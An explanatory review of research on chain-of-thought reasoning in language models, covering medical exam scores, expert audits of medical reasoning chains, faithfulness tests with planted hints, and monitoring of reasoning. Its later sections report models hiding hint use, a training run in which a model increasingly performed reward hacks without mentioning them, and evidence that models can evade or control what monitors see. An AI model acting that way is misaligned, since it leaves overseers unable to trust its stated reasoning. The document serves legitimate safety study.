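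Sprague and colleagues then tested 14 models on 20 datasets, explicitly telling the models to answer immediately in the direct condition, and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from reasoning came from cases in which the question or response contained an equals sign.

They also ran paired tests, which the Vienna study lacks, with a strict correction for the number of comparisons. They found a significant gain on StrategyQA for 10 of the 14 models, but little or no gain on CommonsenseQA. In the Vienna study, Kojima's sentence similarly gave a large gain on StrategyQA and a gain of 0.01 on CommonsenseQA. Both papers use the same example from CommonsenseQA, a question about where on a river to catch water in an upright cup, which anyone who knows what a waterfall is can answer without reasoning.

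To find out why chains of thought help with maths, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. A model first turned a word problem into a short computer program. It then either gave the result directly or worked through the program step by step. In a third condition, the researchers ran the program on a computer. In most cases, the plan accounted for little of the gain. Most of the gain came from working through the steps in writing, and running the program on a computer usually gave even better results. A medical diagnosis can rarely be reduced to steps that a program could execute, which may be why reasoning prompts help less with medical questions.

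*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites evidence that models can still reach right answers when the reasoning in a prompt's worked examples is invalid, as long as the prompt is coherent. It also cites a study of planning puzzles in which worked examples helped only when they closely resembled the test problems.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether asking a model to reason still helps when the model specialises in reasoning.

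More detailed instructions can still make a model's reasoning look more thorough without improving the decision that follows from it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested nine models with a four-step procedure for planning experiments that should reveal which of several mechanisms is at work. All nine got higher average scores for the predictions in their reasoning. How well their experiments could distinguish the mechanisms changed less, and not always for the better.

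### Medical exams in 2026

Models' scores on medical exams have risen a great deal since the Vienna study. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran 14 models on four sets of medical questions in September 2026. For three of the sets, they also removed the answer options and had another model judge the free-text answers. The averages in the table cover 12 of the 14 models.

| Dataset | Best model | Human expert | Average with options | Average without options |
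|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.7% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 59.3% |
| MedMCQA | 83.8% | 90.0% | 76.3% | 40.7% |
| MedBullets (US exam preparation) | 89.1% | none published | 78.0% | 49.6% |
| PubmedQA | 81.6% | 78.0% | not given | not tested |

The best MedQA score corresponds to an alpha of about 0.93, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4 in the Vienna study. This gap probably exaggerates the progress, since the newer test had four options instead of five and the older one used only 33 questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal list a score of 86.1% for GPT-4 in 2023. These results also don't show how much reasoning contributes, because there is no matching test of the same models without it.

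Without the options, average accuracy over the three datasets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Nananukul and Kejriwal take this as a sign that multiple-choice scores partly measure skill at using the options. That is plausible, but some questions make little sense without the options, such as one that asks for "the true statement" about a particular tooth.

The models may also have reasoned less in the second test. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question (including the prompt) with the options and about 530 without them. Its accuracy fell by 36.8 points, and some of that drop could be due to reasoning less.

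To look for contamination, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed the models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions. On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. In a check of 120 successful reconstructions, 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and none reproduced a distinctive detail of the original, so the difference in accuracy may not be due to memorization.

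In another test, models saw the first half of a question and had to complete it. Telling them which dataset the question came from made almost no difference, and even with that information only 10 of 2,160 completions nearly matched the original wording. Nananukul and Kejriwal found no sign of verbatim memorisation. A model could still have learned the answers from discussions or paraphrases of the questions, which these tests would probably miss.

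Faulty questions also remain a problem. All 12 models missed 107 of the 3,076 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the official answers and judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician has checked these judgements.

Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, point out that exam questions often omit context a clinician would need. They built a benchmark from real hospital data, and even advanced models did substantially worse on its clinical decisions than on exams.

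## Whether the written reasoning is sound and shows how the model decided

The expert review by Liévin and colleagues is the closest look at whether the medical chains in ThoughtSource are sound. Samwald didn't co-write their paper, but Valentin Liévin, Christoffer Hother and Ole Winther co-wrote both it and *ThoughtSource*.

### An expert reads 50 chains

The expert was Hother, who works in clinical immunology at a Danish hospital. He read 50 chains that text-davinci-002 had written for US medical licensing questions and assessed how well the model reasoned, recalled medical knowledge and understood the question. For each skill, he noted whether a chain contained at least one success and whether it contained at least one failure, so the same chain could count under both.

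| Found at least once | 16 chains with right answers | 34 chains with wrong answers | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning step | 15 | 20 | 35 (70%) |
| Incorrect reasoning step | 2 | 29 | 31 (62%) |
| Correct recall of knowledge | 14 | 22 | 36 (72%) |
| Incorrect or insufficient knowledge | 4 | 25 | 29 (58%) |
| Correct reading of the question | 16 | 29 | 45 (90%) |
| Incorrect reading of the question | 1 | 17 | 18 (36%) |

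Liévin and colleagues conclude that the chains are "often sound", which is generous. At most 19 of the 50 are sound if every step has to be correct, because the other 31 contain a reasoning error. Among the 16 chains that led to right answers, two contained a reasoning error, four had a gap or error in knowledge and one misread the question. Depending on how these faults overlap, between 9 and 12 of the 16 had none. Wei and colleagues found a much higher share of faultless chains behind right answers on school arithmetic, so a right answer seems to be weaker evidence of good reasoning on a medical exam than on arithmetic problems.

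These numbers are rough. Nobody else annotated the chains, so there is no way to tell whether another doctor would have agreed with Hother. The model also did unusually badly on this sample, getting 32% of the questions right, compared with about 46% on the whole test. A score of 32% is close to chance, so some of the 16 right answers may have been luck.

Hother also judged 47% of the chains with wrong answers to be inconclusive, meaning that the model hadn't narrowed the options down to one. The extraction prompt still made it name a letter. Liévin and colleagues noticed that the model chose some letters too often. They speculate that it fell back on A or D when it couldn't answer, in which case the chain doesn't explain the answer.

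### Three chains about one patient

One of their published examples concerns a 9-year-old boy with leukaemia who develops a fever and a shortage of white blood cells after chemotherapy. His cancer cells carry t(9;22), an exchange of material between chromosomes 9 and 22. The task is to identify which factor most strongly indicates a poor prognosis: his age, the chromosome finding, the fever and low cell count, or his initial symptoms. The right answer is the chromosome finding. The same model answered the question under three different cues.

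- *Inductive reasoning:* The model wrote that children generally do better than adults and that the chromosome abnormality indicates a poor prognosis. It went on to the fever and the initial symptoms, concluded that all of these factors indicate a poor prognosis, and chose the chromosome finding.
- *Thinking like a medical expert:* It called age the most important factor, on the grounds that children under 10 relapse much more often, and chose age.
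- *Differential diagnosis:* It decided that an infection had probably caused the fever, listed the boy's age, chromosomes and initial symptoms as risk factors for infection, and chose age.

The chain with the right answer is unsound because its conclusion contradicts what the model had just written about children, and it gives no reason to prefer one factor over the others. The expert-style chain is more coherent but has a false premise, since children of this age generally do better than older ones. The differential diagnosis mostly answers a different question. A reader who saw only one of these chains might take it for the model's settled view, but a small change in the prompt reversed what the model wrote about age.

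### Voting over 100 chains

Writing out the reasoning made almost no difference to this model's score on the licensing questions. It got 46.0% right with direct prompting and an average of 46.1% with five chain-of-thought cues. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered its score from 44.0% to 40.4% on MedMCQA and from 73.2% to 59.9% on PubmedQA.

Liévin and colleagues got more out of chains by combining many of them. They gave five worked examples to Codex, an OpenAI model with extra training on computer code, and sampled 100 chains per question, with enough randomness for the reasoning and the answer to vary. They then counted how many of the chains ended in each answer:

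estimated probability of an answer ≈ chains ending in that answer / all chains sampled

Codex scored 60.2%, just above the 60% pass mark, when its most common answer to each question was used. It scored 52.9% without voting in another comparison in the paper.

Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model reaches the right option in 40% of its chains and each of three wrong options in 20%. A vote over 100 chains will nearly always pick the right option. If a wrong option is the most common, a vote is more likely than a single chain to pick it. A vote among the three leukaemia chains would have chosen age by two to one.

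The vote shares were also fairly well calibrated, meaning answers with about 70% of the votes were right about 70% of the time. A doctor could therefore treat a divided vote as a reason for doubt. But the vote doesn't explain the answer, because chains that agree on an answer may give incompatible reasons for it, and the vote doesn't distinguish between them.

### Harder cases and newer models

Newer models have far more medical knowledge, but they can still miss an inference that a doctor would make. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) compares a physician's explanation with one from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The patient is a 22-year-old man whose lips and tongue swelled after a football hit him in the face. He has no rash, and he has had similar symptoms before. The physician recognises hereditary angioedema, a protein deficiency that causes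 such swelling, and chooses fresh frozen plasma. The model identifies angioedema but not the hereditary kind, and chooses epinephrine, the standard treatment for a severe allergic reaction. Its explanation mentions that plasma can help in hereditary cases, but doesn't connect this with the patient's history.

Merenda and colleagues tested 77 models on difficult medical questions. They also sorted 150 questions by the reasoning a doctor would need: forming a hypothesis from the findings (abduction), working out what follows from it (deduction), doing both in turn, or generalising from data (induction). Only OpenAI's o3 scored above 50% in three categories, and every model struggled with induction. However, all 50 induction questions came from PubmedQA, so the difficulty may have been with that dataset rather than with induction. Most of the 150 questions also came from a collection limited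 to questions that most earlier systems got wrong, which lowers scores.

The scores are for final answers, so they're only indirect evidence about the chains of thought. Merenda and colleagues cite more direct evidence from MedR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark on which models often left out critical steps in complex tasks such as planning treatment.

### Thirty-seven principles for judging a response

Hother's six categories are a fairly coarse way to judge reasoning. Hebenstreit, Praas and Samwald tried to draw up a fuller set of criteria in *A collection of principles for guiding and evaluating large language models* (2023). They extracted 220 principles from 30 documents on subjects including explainability, AI safety, ethics and human critical thinking, and condensed them to 37.

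Nine of the 37 criteria concern reasoning. One combines five requirements: a response must be "plausible, logically valid, sound, consistent and coherent". The leukaemia chain that reached the right answer would fail the consistency requirement. Other criteria cover appropriate confidence, correct mathematics and code, and freedom from cognitive biases and fallacies.

The researchers asked 66 experts to rate the principles, and 7 did so. The median rating for most principles was "important" or "very important", although ratings for some spanned the whole range from "not important" upwards. Seven volunteers are too few to settle which principles matter most. Hebenstreit and colleagues call the work preliminary and acknowledge that they chose the final set by subjective judgement.

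Their paper mentions faithfulness as a concern in its background section, but none of the 37 principles requires a model's stated reasoning to match the process behind its answer. The closest are a principle against deception and one calling for a clear statement of the "causal relationships underlying the response". But reasoning can be unfaithful without being deceptive if the model has no way to report what drove its answer, and "causal relationships" most naturally refers to causes in the subject matter, such as why a chromosome abnormality worsens a prognosis. Faithfulness may be missing because most of the principles cover things a reader can check in a response.

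### Testing faithfulness with hints

*Critique of impure reason* treats understanding how a medical model reasons as equivalent to making it explainable, and finds surprisingly few medical studies that look into it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether chains of thought are faithful enough to provide that understanding. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they slipped hints into questions. Applied to the man with the swollen tongue, the test would go like this:

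1. The researchers ask the question and record the model's answer, say plasma.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that an expert favours epinephrine.
3. If the model switches to epinephrine, the hint probably caused the change, because nothing else in the prompt is different.
4. They check whether the chain mentions relying on the hint. If it gives only medical reasons, it omits something that changed the answer.

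The study added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

Models trained to reason may still improve on earlier ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though that study used only one kind of hint.

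Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped. At least one justification must be wrong, and something other than the stated reasons, such as a tendency to say yes, may have produced both answers.

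A more serious objection is that a chain can leave out the hint and still be faithful, as the 2025 reply *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues. The hint test shows that a chain is incomplete, but the steps it does include may still have influenced the answer. Still, if the model had followed a stray remark in the patient's notes, that would matter a great deal to a doctor deciding whether to trust its recommendation.

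### Whether the written steps affect the answer

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, directly tested how reasoning steps influence a model's answer. They had five open models write reasoning chains for difficult multiple-choice questions, cut each chain off at 10%, 20% and so on of its length, and forced the model to answer immediately from the partial chain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the models scored between 30.8% and 42.3% with no chain and between 49.0% and 73.1% with the whole chain.

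To test whether the chain's content mattered, the researchers replaced the chain with other text of the same length. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with having no chain, across all five models and two sets of questions.

| Text given to the model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Its own chain | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Its own chain with the tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |
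| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A chain written for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from reasoning about the question, rather than from extra length or text that merely sounds like reasoning. However, on GPQA Diamond, the models answered 7–11% of questions correctly without a chain but incorrectly with the full chain. Ballon and colleagues don't assume that the chains are faithful explanations. As with Wei and colleagues' experiments, an average gain doesn't show that they are.

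Researchers have begun to run similar tests on medical reasoning. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) audits medical chains of thought by perturbing them, and its title indicates an unfavourable verdict. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) examines the faithfulness of closed-source models.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

Training can accidentally make chains less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

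Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

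The share of its hacks that the model mentioned had fallen from 88.8% to 63.6% by the end, a much smaller relative drop than the one in hacking-related terms. Perhaps it had started to describe hacks in milder language, which a keyword search would be more likely to miss than a careful reader. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Chains as a warning system

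A chain can be useful without being a complete explanation, because someone monitoring a model for misbehaviour only needs it to contain enough clues. Researchers call how well this works monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, recommends monitoring chains alongside other safety methods and warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. The safety chapter of the European Union's code for AI developers lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure.

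*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when they could read the chain than when they saw only the model's actions, and that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains were typically easier to monitor. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding about long, unfaithful chains, because a chain can omit a hint and still contain many other clues.

Some researchers also argue that the hint test understates how well written reasoning can reveal dangerous behaviour. They reason that a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but if a task is so hard that the model needs the chain to complete it, the important steps should appear there. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges this argument. It reports monitoring failures at three levels of necessity in experiments on four models from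 the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, so a monitor can evidently miss what matters in the chain even when the model needs to write it.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they studied two indirect measures, which they call imperfect: how well a model solves problems without a chain, and how well it can control what its chain contains. A model that is good at both could do more without its chain showing it. Better pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and some design changes improved reasoning without a chain. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase control over the chain.

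The evidence on whether models can control their chains of thought is mixed. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this, and that control declined with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than other models, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

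In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports from its own testing that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a training method that substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. On three benchmarks, the method also helped monitors predict the safety-related behaviour of models that hadn't been made harder to monitor.
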